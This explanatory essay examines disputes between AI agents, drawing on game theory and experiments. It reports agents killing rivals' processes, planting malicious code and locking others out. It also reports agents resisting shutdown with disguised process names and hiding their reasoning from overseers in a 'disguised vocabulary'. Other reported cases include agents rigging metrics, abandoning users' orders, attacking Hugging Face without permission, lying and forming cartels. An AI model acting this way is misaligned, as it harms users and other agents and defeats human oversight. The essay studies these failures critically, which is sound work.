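# How AI agents should handle grievances and disputes with other agents

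## What a dispute between agents is

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, in which the model plans a step, carries it out with its tools, looks at the result and plans again. Agents increasingly work alongside each other on systems that several people share, where one agent can undo another's work. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for agents that answer to different people, describes an ordinary case. Alice and Bob are engineers on the same software team. Alice's agent, which looks after security, decides to fix a bug in how the software checks whether a login has expired, which means changing two files. At the same time, Bob's agent, which looks after code quality, decides to tidy up the login code by rewriting those two files and a third. Neither agent tells the other. If Bob's agent finishes second and saves its version over the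 other, Alice's agent will find its fix gone when it comes back to check.

It could put the fix back, or write to Bob's agent or to Alice. It could also lock Bob's agent out of the files, if its permissions allow that.

Agents have many chances to collide like this. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from agents. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's, and 40% of the codebases had such overlaps. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that most of the overlap comes from a single company's agent opening several requests at once, and that nearly a fifth of those same-company pairs clash in the text of the files. In about 27% of the clashes, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. Software is the most visible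 setting, but Qian and colleagues expect the same trouble among agents that plan a family trip, draft the two sides of a contract or compete for time on a shared computing cluster.

### The terms

Alice is her agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. Bob's agent is the counterpart, the other agent in a dealing or dispute. A grievance is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that another agent has wronged it or the people it acts for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses words like "plan" and "negotiate" for patterns of behaviour, without implying human-like understanding or intent. "Belief" can be used the same way here, to mean that the agent reasons and acts as it would if the wrong had happened.

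A grievance becomes a dispute when the agent raises it with the other side, and it stays one until they settle it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a paper in the sociology of law, divides the development of human disputes into three stages: naming (noticing that an experience was an injury), blaming (holding someone at fault for it) and claiming (telling that party and asking for a remedy). Its example is a shipyard worker who accepts trouble breathing as part of the job, then comes to see it as a disease, then holds the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. That process can take a decade, whereas Alice's agent can go from noticing a missing fix to making an accusation in seconds.

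Felstiner and colleagues use "dispute" only for a claim that the other side has rejected, though they count stalling and compromise offers as rejection. A wider sense that includes unanswered claims suits agents better, because an agent that gets no answer cannot easily tell whether its counterpart has refused or has finished its task and shut down. And, as Lempert argued in *Grievances and Legitimacy*, someone whose claim has been neither denied nor satisfied still has the original complaint.

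Retaliation is a harmful or uncooperative act done because of an earlier wrong, real or supposed. If Alice's agent deletes Bob's rewrite because its own fix disappeared, that is retaliation, even if Bob's agent never touched the fix. Escalation is an increase in the severity of what the parties do or say to each other, as when a deleted file leads to a locked account. Engineers also use "escalate" to mean handing a problem to someone with more authority, but doing that often stops a dispute from getting worse. "Referral" is a clearer word for passing a dispute to a human or another third party to decide.

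### Four causes that look alike

All Alice's agent knows is that its fix was there and now it isn't. At least four different stories end that way.

The most mundane explanation is an accident. Bob's agent may have started from an old copy of the files and saved its work without noticing the change. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, found that a task list kept in an ordinary file loses entries when several agents write to it at once, so an agent could take over a job with no sign that another had claimed it. Accidents can also cause disputes in markets. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer's agent with authority to spend $20,000 on servers. Several days into the negotiation, its principal lowers the limit to $10,000, the amount intended all along. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. If the buyer then tries to back out, the seller's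 agent will think the buyer has broken a promise.

Conflicting instructions are harder to spot, because both agents are doing their jobs properly. According to *Claim Plane* (2026), a design for coordinating coding agents, such a conflict starts before anyone has changed a line, when two agents hold incompatible claims over the same code. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 85 pairs of tasks like this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of sorting it in descending order. Each agent rewrites the same line to meet its own developer's request and leaves out the other's, although one line could do both.

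A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8, given both requests, satisfied both 62% of the time, and 98% of the time when it could debug against the tests. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time. Their merged code typically met only one of the two requests, so one developer's change was missing even though nobody had decided against it. Telling an agent that a peer existed did not help significantly, and letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss.

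An agent can easily mistake a conflict between orders for malice. In experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agents with contradictory orders quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026).

Sometimes the two sides have an agreement but honestly disagree about what it says. Reid and colleagues point to words such as "deadline", "authorised" and "delivery", which can mean different things in different organisations even when both use the same form. A supplier's agent might take the deadline as the day the goods leave the warehouse, while the buyer's agent takes it as the day they arrive. Each agent can then have complied with the agreement as it understood it. More evidence about who did what will not settle the dispute, because somebody has to decide what the word meant. Reid and colleagues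 therefore suggest that organisations name an authoritative reading in advance, so that the dispute can be resolved even if both principals insist their agent acted correctly.

The remaining case is deliberate exploitation. An agent may say it has finished a job when it has not, or exaggerate how urgently it needs a shared resource. It may also deal fairly for a long time and then cheat when the stakes are highest, a pattern Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. An agent can arrive at a cheating strategy while it runs, without its principal asking for it or knowing about it, so a principal whose agent cheats may have sincerely promised fair dealing.

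An agent that mistakes one of these causes for another will probably respond badly. Sabotaging the other agent won't fix an out-of-date file, and if two principals have asked for incompatible things, neither agent can give way without letting its own principal down. Patience with an exploiter lets the exploitation continue. But agents with good intentions can still come into conflict, and they did so before language models. *Even good bots fight* studied Wikipedia's editing bots, simple scripts that need the site's approval and that made about 15% of all edits in 2014. It found that bots built to help did disagree with one another.

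### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory has a standard model of the temptation to exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. To cooperate is to keep to the mutually good course; to defect is to gain at the other's expense. Say two agents share a codebase and have agreed to test their changes against each other's work before saving them. Testing takes time. An agent that skips it finishes sooner and leaves the other to clear up the breakages. With the customary numbers, and the first agent's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

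| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are the temptation to defect alone (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by their order, T > R > P > S. The first agent does better by defecting whether the second cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the second agent, so two agents that each look after themselves get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Taking turns to exploit each other is also worse than steady cooperation, since it averages only 2.5 each.

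Repeating the game changes the calculation, because each player can use its next move to reward or punish the other's last one. Suppose an agent defects against a counterpart that responds by never cooperating with it again. The agent gains 2 points immediately, scoring 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, scoring 1 instead of 3. It breaks even after one more round and is behind after two. If the number of rounds is uncertain, cooperation is the better bet against such a counterpart whenever the chance of another round is above one half. Gentler strategies can also sustain cooperation. The best known is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the counterpart's last move.

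In theory, this fails when both players know which round is the last. Nothing can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't seem to play like that. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect every time. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of the study, suggested that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also distinguished games with a fixed length from games in which another round is always possible.

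The Prisoner's Dilemma fits some disputes better than others. It records whether an agent cooperated or defected but not why, so an accident and a swindle look identical in it. Many cases of conflicting instructions are arguably not Prisoner's Dilemmas, because the agents, like those with the sorting tasks, have nothing to gain from each other's failure and only lack information. The basic game also doesn't let players leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which either player can decline to play, for a payoff somewhere between P and R. Defection is then no longer the best response to every move, because walking away from a defector yields more than defecting in return. An agent in a market can often walk away, but Alice's agent can't as long as its task is in Bob's files.

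### How agents differ from people in a quarrel

Disputes between agents differ from human disputes most obviously in speed. An agent can retaliate within seconds, the other can respond just as fast, and either can leave a script running to continue the dispute. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a group of agents before any human can intervene. Remedies between organisations, such as contract procedures and courts, still move at human speed.

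Agents also keep far better records than people. Felstiner and colleagues list faulty recall as one complication in human disputes, but an agent can leave a trace, a verbatim log of what it read, reasoned, did and saw. Sarkar was able to use a single log shared by all the agents to automatically detect conflicting edits and duplicated work, including kinds of failure that pull request history does not show. Between organisations, though, each side usually holds only its own log, so even a complete log covers only one side of the dispute.

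The other party to a dispute may be one of many copies of the same model. Each copy has its own working memory, so the copy that receives a complaint may know nothing about the copy that caused it. Copies also tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, which any one of them could have mistaken for another agent intruding on its work.

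An agent acts for someone else, and this should restrain it more than it restrains a person. The lost security fix was Alice's, so her agent should not retaliate as if the loss were its own. It should be equally reluctant to concede what is Alice's to give. If it sabotages Bob's agent, it harms Bob, who may have only asked for tidier code. Qian and colleagues stress that independent principals have no single decision-maker above them, so a settlement needs their agreement, a policy they accepted beforehand or an arbiter they both recognise.

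People usually behave better in a dispute because others will hear about it. Agents often lack that pressure. Anthropic describes them as coming to market with no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to, and nobody who will remember them afterwards. Threats of dismissal or liability have little effect on an agent with a temporary identity, and a bad reputation does no harm to one that can return under a new name. How far this applies depends on the setting. A marketplace can check identities, name arbitrators and set periods for cancelling a deal. An agent on the open internet may have none of these protections, and Reid and colleagues advise it to treat any stranger as a possible adversary.

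### The steps of handling a grievance

An agent in the position of Alice's has a series of things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Establish what happened and why, starting with whether anyone did wrong at all.
2. Choose between retaliating and letting the matter pass, by a rule that allows for mistakes on both sides. Models come to this choice with leanings of their own, some far more forgiving than others.
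3. Keep any response within limits, so that it costs the counterpart and its principal no more than the wrong can justify.
4. Tell the counterpart what went wrong and what would put it right, then repair the working relationship.
5. Refer the dispute to a human or an arbitrator if the two agents cannot settle it, or if the decision was never theirs to make.

The developers' role is to train agents to follow these steps and to test whether they still do so during a dispute.

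## How disputes between AI agents escalate

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three AI agents had incompatible tasks. The agents were copies of the same Claude model, each running on its own virtual machine. A fourth virtual machine held an application's server code, written in Python. The researchers asked one copy to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model they tested.

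The copies consistently ended up in what the researchers call a turf war. They were convinced that the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and planted malicious code that looked like someone else's work. Some of that code could copy itself, and the attacks grew more aggressive over time.

Each agent had a routine programming job and no instructions to attack anyone. None of them knew that two other agents had the same job in a different language.

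### A conflict by design and one by accident

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers set up the conflict by writing contradictory orders for the agents and giving them root access, an administrator's power to change anything on a machine. Ordinary use seldom combines the two, so the commentary treats the experiment as a stress test. It can show how a conflict develops, but not how often conflicts start. Every agent was a Claude model, so the experiment also doesn't show how a Claude agent would behave towards another company's agent.

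Anthropic wrote that something it had seen in real deployment inspired the test, but didn't describe the case. Two months earlier, however, it had described one that looks similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, contains a short account of a fight that nobody planned. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model.)

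The agents were copies of Mythos 5 working on maths problems. The software that launched them sometimes put several in the same folder by mistake, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They started new processes under disguised names, launched what they called decoys and left scripts running in the background to shut down duplicates.

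These agents had no contradictory orders. One agent can solve a maths problem without preventing another from solving it, and a few separate folders would have removed most of the friction. The accident answers part of the objection to the experiment by showing that agents can end up fighting without being given incompatible goals. It is still a single case. Anthropic found it by automatically monitoring most of its internal traffic, which mixes ordinary work with tests, and called such fights very rare. Their rarity there is a poor guide to how often customers' agents fight, since those agents work in other settings and alongside other companies' models.

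### From a blocked task to a lock-in

In both cases, an obstacle led to a lasting conflict in much the same way. The agents were obstructed, inferred hostility, protected themselves, counter-attacked, and then became locked into the conflict. At each step, they could have done something less damaging.

Disputes start when something blocks an agent's work, such as a changed file or a dead process. Nothing hostile has happened yet, and an agent that checks who else is using the machine may avoid escalating. In the turf war, evidence of conflicting orders was presumably available early on, since an agent that keeps installing a Go version of the backend has probably been told to. The agents that later made peace did so after working out that the others had conflicting orders, and they could have asked about that before doing any damage.

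The commentary argues that a coordinator with real control would have prevented the dispute by picking one language before work began. Just giving an agent a title probably isn't enough. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents built a computer game together, and appointing one of them "CEO" in the instructions made little difference to the outcome. The commentary attributes this to the CEO having only a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control a budget.

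Without a coordinator, the agents guessed wrongly at what was happening. In the turf war, they concluded that other agents were acting maliciously. Some of the maths agents thought an automated filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and killing their processes when it found any, so they decided to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This couldn't have protected them, because other agents in the same folder were killing the processes, but it could make their reasoning harder for Anthropic's staff to follow. An agent that misjudges other agents in this way can end up hiding its reasoning from its own overseers. The maths agents might have avoided this by running a harmless process with none of the suspect words anywhere near it and checking whether that died too.

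Copies of one model are especially prone to escalating disputes because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while able to talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at once. If three copies each suspect the other two, all three will start defending themselves, and each will see the others' defences as proof that its suspicion was right.

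Harm to others usually begins with self-protection. A script that kills duplicate processes protects the agent that wrote it, but it is an attack on any other agent whose processes it kills. This can escalate with no sign of hostility, as happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so to avoid being crowded out, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and crowded out nearly everyone, with only 117 jobs accepted.

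Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, though it says this would depend on the models and their instructions. The commentary favors limits that agents cannot change, such as a cap on requests and a minimum wait between them. Such limits look safer for the queue, because a cap holds even if one agent never reads the forum.

By the counter-attack stage, agents are deliberately targeting each other. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass its Rust version off as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone. A Mythos Preview agent considered the more drastic step of taking away the other two agents' access. It acknowledged in its reasoning that this would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but argued for doing it anyway because the alternative could be an endless war that made the system unusable. The agent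 had already recognized the important point, that the others might be colleagues, and it could have stopped deploying and told its user instead of choosing between a lockout and an endless war.

Lock-in is the point at which the conflict continues, or its result stands, without anyone making a further decision. This happens, for example, when a script kills a rival's programs in a loop. It also happens when an agent's account is disabled, because that agent can't repair the damage and may not be able to answer a peace offer. Any of the agents can back down before lock-in, but afterward only a human or the agent that still has access can reopen the matter.

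### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the turf-war episodes into four outcomes. Some ended by force, when one agent revoked the others' access. Some ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up. Some ended in a truce, when all three agents agreed to stand down or settled on another arrangement. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out, and the unresolved ones numbered in the dozens. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

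The runs were less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic classified runs by their final state, so these count as truces, just like runs in which no agent lost access. The reversals are encouraging because they show that even a lockout need not be final, but they depended on the winner changing course. A more capable agent can also use force sooner, and Anthropic concluded that the Mythos models were not strictly better at making peace, since they often locked the others out before resolving things productively.

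An agent that quietly stops work leaves its user without the new backend and, unless it reports back, without any idea why. It also leaves the most stubborn agent in control of the program. The agents that gave up did spare everyone further damage by refusing to escalate, which makes their passivity easy to mistake for good behaviour.

Anthropic suspects that the older models did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do, and so kept escalating to carry out their own instructions. That fits how the successful episodes turned around, but it is an interpretation of the agents' behaviour. Anthropic did not test it by, for instance, telling some agents about the others' orders and comparing the results.

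Newer models also avoid conflict by working separately. In the game-building experiment, groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, because the changes often clashed and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes merged. Working separately is good enough in a game with plenty to build, but it didn't help in the turf war, where all three agents had to change the same backend.

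### Truces at the users' expense

In the better truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders and stopped attacking. They apologized in notes or in the messages attached to code changes, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly by hiding a program from them. Whether or not the apologies did any good, asking for a human was right, because the agents could agree to stop fighting but had no authority to decide which language the backend should use.

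In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents decided themselves which backend to keep. They proposed that each agent write its own version and that the best-performing one stay. The agent working in Rust had noticed that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that seemed neutral enough for the others to accept but would still favour Rust. It also reminded itself not to be seen choosing metrics to suit itself. The other two agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the work their users had asked for.

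The performance test had some merit, since at most one of the three agents could have its way and a test is a better way to choose than a race to lock the others out. It also ended the damage. But speed was the Rust agent's criterion, and a team that asks for Go may care more about having code its own engineers can maintain. The commentary argues that the right to decide whether the job was done had passed from the users to the agents without anyone noticing. It adds that stronger models won't fix this by themselves, because agents that are better at negotiating can also bargain away their instructions more smoothly. It recommends keeping acceptance of the finished work out of the agents' negotiations.

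The agents could have run the same contest, left the Python version in place and sent the results to their users. The contest would still have produced useful evidence, and the users would have made the decision, which was theirs to make.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson raises a related worry about how readily agents will drop their own task for one that a group has adopted. The worry arose from a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission to attack the AI company Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Agents in the language contest also followed the group and abandoned their original instructions, though the consequences were less serious. An agent trained only to avoid conflict might do this more often.

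### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Agents can get into a fight within four hours, but a feud takes longer to develop. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations. It ran five versions of the town, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four versions used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents could talk, trade, form relationships and remember how others had treated them. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade this in three separate places, including the tool descriptions.

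Agents in the towns could also file a complaint at the police station, or go to the town hall and propose a penalty for a particular agent. A penalty needed 70% of the vote to pass. The table counts only successful punches, thefts and arson as crimes.

| Town | Agents alive at the end, out of 10 | Crimes over the 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | A rapid rise, until the last agent died |
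| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | A steady rise throughout |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, with a quick rise that then levelled off |

These results come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same broad pattern, but the numbers varied, and they don't claim to have ranked the models. They used cheaper variants to keep down the cost of a 15-day run, so the flagship models might have behaved differently.

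The Grok town collapsed fastest, and its whole population was dead within four days. Violence and arson made up most of its crimes, but violence didn't kill agents directly. Agents in these towns died only when they ran out of energy or when the others voted to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, though they hardly fought at all. The crime totals don't separate first attacks from retaliation, so they don't show how much of the Grok town's violence was retaliatory.

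The Gemini town is in some ways the more worrying example because its conflict didn't subside. All ten agents survived, and they kept committing crimes at a nearly constant rate for the full 15 days.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents called Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes, including 53 of the 55 fires. A third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, so the model can't be the whole explanation. In 8,168 actions, the two Claude agents committed three crimes, two thefts and a punch, all by an agent called Kade. Akkil and colleagues see this as a small example of normative drift, in which agents take on the habits of those around them, but three acts by one agent are weak evidence for it. Kade might have been reacting to something specific, in a town where two neighbours kept starting fires, and the totals don't show which explanation is right.

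The Grok agents changed much more. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, although Flora and Mira lived there too. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. They may also have faced fewer provocations, with two other Grok agents around instead of nine. Either way, an agent's behaviour in isolation is a weak predictor of how it will behave in a dispute.

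The mixed town's agents had somewhere to complain, but that didn't save the town. They voted more than the agents in any other town, yet only around 55% of their votes were in favour, well short of the 70% a proposal needed to pass. If votes on penalties split the same way, an agent with a sound complaint about arson would have had trouble getting anything done about it.

The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception of the five. In 18 verified cases, agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help, when the town's records showed they still had some. An agent that gave away credits because it believed this had a legitimate grievance. The researchers also used another model to look for deception, and it flagged some truthful reports of theft and arson as fabrications. In the mixed town, only 12 of the model's 28 flags were correct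 when checked against the records. In a real dispute, an automated judge that made the same mistake would punish the victim for complaining.

The Claude town ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that did worst in Anthropic's turf war. The model went 15 days without a recorded crime in the town but sabotaged copies of itself within hours in the turf war. The settings differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but two differences stand out. The town's rules named the forbidden acts and repeated them next to the tools, whereas the agents in the turf war had a job to finish and root access to do it. Also, no agent in the town had orders that required another agent to fail. A clean record in a peaceful environment therefore doesn't show what an agent will do when someone blocks its task.

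Small differences between the towns on the first day grew, and within the first week their crime counts had clearly diverged. Akkil and colleagues think it may be possible to predict from the first days where a population is heading, which would give an operator time to step in. In the turf war, an operator would have had minutes or hours to do so.

### How little developers test for this

As of the end of August 2026, developers' system cards contained almost no tests of how agents interact with other agents. Anderson found only some basic tests of what agents could do together, in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. The simulation does provoke disputes, and Claude models in it lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior partly to training meant to make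 the models resist hostile agents.

A mistakenly shared folder set off the fight among the maths agents, which monitoring revealed after it had happened. Anderson expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller and smaller mistakes could set off conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to be cooperating.

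## Establish what happened and why

The agents in Anthropic's turf war attacked each other because they mistook contradictory orders for sabotage. Alice's agent could make the same mistake about its missing security fix. Its response will depend largely on how it explains the loss, so it should look for the cause before treating the loss as a wrong.

People's responses depend on their explanations too. In *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) asked 1,299 children in nine countries to imagine ten small injuries that might or might not be deliberate, such as another child bumping them into a puddle. The children thought the act was deliberate in 38.5% of cases. When they did, they expected to respond aggressively 19.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% when the same children thought it was an accident. These are predictions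 rather than observed behavior, and the study doesn't prove that assuming hostility causes aggression. But assuming hostility can help provoke it. Nature Middle East (2015) reported that other people start to react badly to an aggressive child, which strengthens the child's habit of seeing hostility.

Language models don't seem especially suspicious when they are only bystanders. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and asked why the employee then reported them or kept quiet. People given the same story suggested a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, while the model did so in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added one sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.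 An agent that has just lost its work, or whose notes describe an earlier fight, may likewise have enough reason to suspect malice. That would fit the turf war, though Wu and Shi didn't test models that had been wronged themselves.

### What to check, and in what order

An agent should first save the current files, logs, messages and timestamps, because its own repairs might destroy this evidence. For example, if Alice's agent immediately restores its fix, it may overwrite the version that shows what Bob's agent did.

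It should also keep what it saw separate from what it suspects. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, had six agents handle successive steps in a supply chain and file a report on each. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, then asked a separate auditor model to find it. In 95% of episodes where the auditor read the agents' reports, it named a step that one of them had already suggested. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents, none of them suggested the right step in 59.5% of episodes. The auditor found the fault in only 4.1% of those, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Working from the original documents, the same auditor scored 60.3%.

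When the agents had suggested the wrong step, deleting the line in which each agent named its suspect, but keeping its observations, raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%. When they had suggested the right step, the same deletion lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. In some other episodes there was no fault, but an agent raised a false alarm. The auditor then blamed an innocent party in 34.4% or 62.6% of those episodes, depending on which model the agents ran. An accusation is useful if it is correct, but the accuser usually can't be sure that it is. It is probably safest for an agent to hand over the raw record along with any opinion, so that the reader can check the opinion against the record.

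Next, the agent should look for its own mistakes. Alice's agent might find that its save never went through, or that a script it left running restored the old file. It should also check whether it did anything to Bob's agent first.

Models may be less likely to blame an agent for a failure when they are that agent. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) gave six models accounts of failures that either the agent or circumstances could plausibly have caused. Each model judged each account twice, once as the agent involved and once as an outside auditor. In 100 accounts of two agents working together, the models changed their verdict with their role in 26% to 39% of cases. When the verdict changed, they usually blamed circumstances as the agent and blamed the agent as the auditor. The accounts had no right answer, but a model's verdict shouldn't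 depend on its role.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found less self-favouring. In a shared task, agents were less inclined than people to take credit for successes and avoid blame for failures. However, they chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, so they may just have been reluctant to blame anyone.

Telling an agent to be objective is unlikely to be enough, and Li and colleagues argue that it typically produces more defensive justifications. They also had models diagnose real errors in both roles, which helped some models find the true cause more often but made GLM-4.6 slightly worse at it. A log is a more reliable check on the agent's account.

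Alice's agent then needs to check what the two sides had agreed. If nobody had told Bob's agent to stay out of the login files, it broke no promise by rewriting them. If there was a rule, Alice's agent should read the current version, since Alice or Bob may have changed it. It should also consider whether Bob's agent could have honestly understood a word like "delivery" differently.

After that, it should look for an innocent cause, and for a fact that would distinguish it from a deliberate act. For example, if the version that Bob's agent started from predates the fix, Bob's agent probably never saw the fix. If that version contains the fix and Bob's agent removed only those lines, an accident is much less likely, although Bob may have asked for the removal. According to *The sinister attribution error*, people under scrutiny often overestimate how much attention others are paying to them,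 and so read too much into actions that may have nothing to do with them. The maths agents that thought a filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words made a similar error.

Even with good records, finding the cause is hard. Arslan cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method in that work identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

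Finally, the agent should ask its counterpart. Only Bob's agent can say what orders it had, and it can answer in seconds. Experiments with people suggest that talking about errors helps. *How to cope with "noise" social dilemmas* (2004) found that communication reduced the damage errors did to cooperation, because it improved people's impressions of each other's intentions. In the second of its two studies, communication helped only people with low trust.

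Agents almost always act for someone else, which may make it harder for them to interpret others' actions charitably. *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues, 2017) found that people representing groups coped worse with errors than people playing for themselves, because they were less likely to think the other side meant well. An exploiter can also lie when asked what happened, so Alice's agent should ask for something it can verify, such as which version Bob's agent opened.

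### How much one defection proves

When the inquiry doesn't establish what happened and why, the agent has to judge how likely its counterpart is to be an exploiter. Suppose that 10% of counterparts are exploiters, which defect 60% of the time, and that the other 90% mean to cooperate but defect by accident 5% of the time. Among 1,000 counterparts, the 100 exploiters would produce 60 defections in the first round and the other 900 would produce 45. If an agent's counterpart defects in the first round, the chance that it is an exploiter is therefore 60 in 105, or about 57%.

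If the same counterpart defects again, the probability that it is an exploiter rises to about 94%. About 36 of the 100 exploiters will defect twice in a row, but only two or three of the 900 honest agents will.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result more quickly. The odds that the other agent is an exploiter start at 1 to 9. An exploiter is 12 times as likely to defect as an honest agent (60% versus 5%), so each defection multiplies the odds by 12. They become 12 to 9 after one defection and 144 to 9 after two.

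The answer depends heavily on how often honest agents make mistakes:

| Honest agents' error rate | Chance of an exploiter after one defection | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 57% | 94% |
| 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |

An agent needs a rough idea of how error-prone its surroundings are. In a codebase where agents often overwrite each other's work by accident, one lost change is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

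The 94% figure also holds only if accidents are independent, and often they aren't. For example, an agent working from an old copy may overwrite the same fix twice. If one accident leads straight to another half the time, two defections in a row raise the probability that the other agent is an exploiter to only about 62%.

The calculation also assumes that the counterpart isn't responding to anything. Suppose the honest agents play tit-for-tat, still with a 5% error rate, and the agent doing the calculation defected in the previous round. Honest counterparts will now defect 95% of the time, more often than exploiters do. A defection should then lower the agent's estimate of the probability that it is facing an exploiter from 10% to about 7%. The agent therefore needs to check its own conduct before it counts the other side's offences.

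At 57%, the odds that the counterpart is an exploiter are only 4 to 3. Treating it as one makes sense on average only if the harm to an honest agent would be less than four-thirds of the benefit of stopping an exploiter. After two independent defections, that limit rises to 16 times the benefit. Locking Bob's agent out of the code could set Bob back a day, which is hard to justify after one lost fix. Alice's agent could instead move its work to a separate branch and ask to review changes to the login files before they are merged. If it has misjudged Bob's agent, it can drop both precautions within minutes.

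A reversible response also lets the agent keep learning about its counterpart. If the counterpart cooperates in the next three rounds, the probability that it is an exploiter falls from 57% to about 9%, slightly below where it started. A counterpart that has been locked out can't provide that evidence. When a first defection is very damaging, the agent can still respond firmly and reversibly, for example by suspending the counterpart's access until a human has looked at what happened.

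People find it hard to allow for errors, even when they know errors occur. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) describes an experiment in which people exchanged coins with a partner that was really a program. Each coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The program played tit-for-tat, giving back as many coins as it had last received. In some groups, the computer occasionally removed two coins from a gift, and the players knew this could happen.

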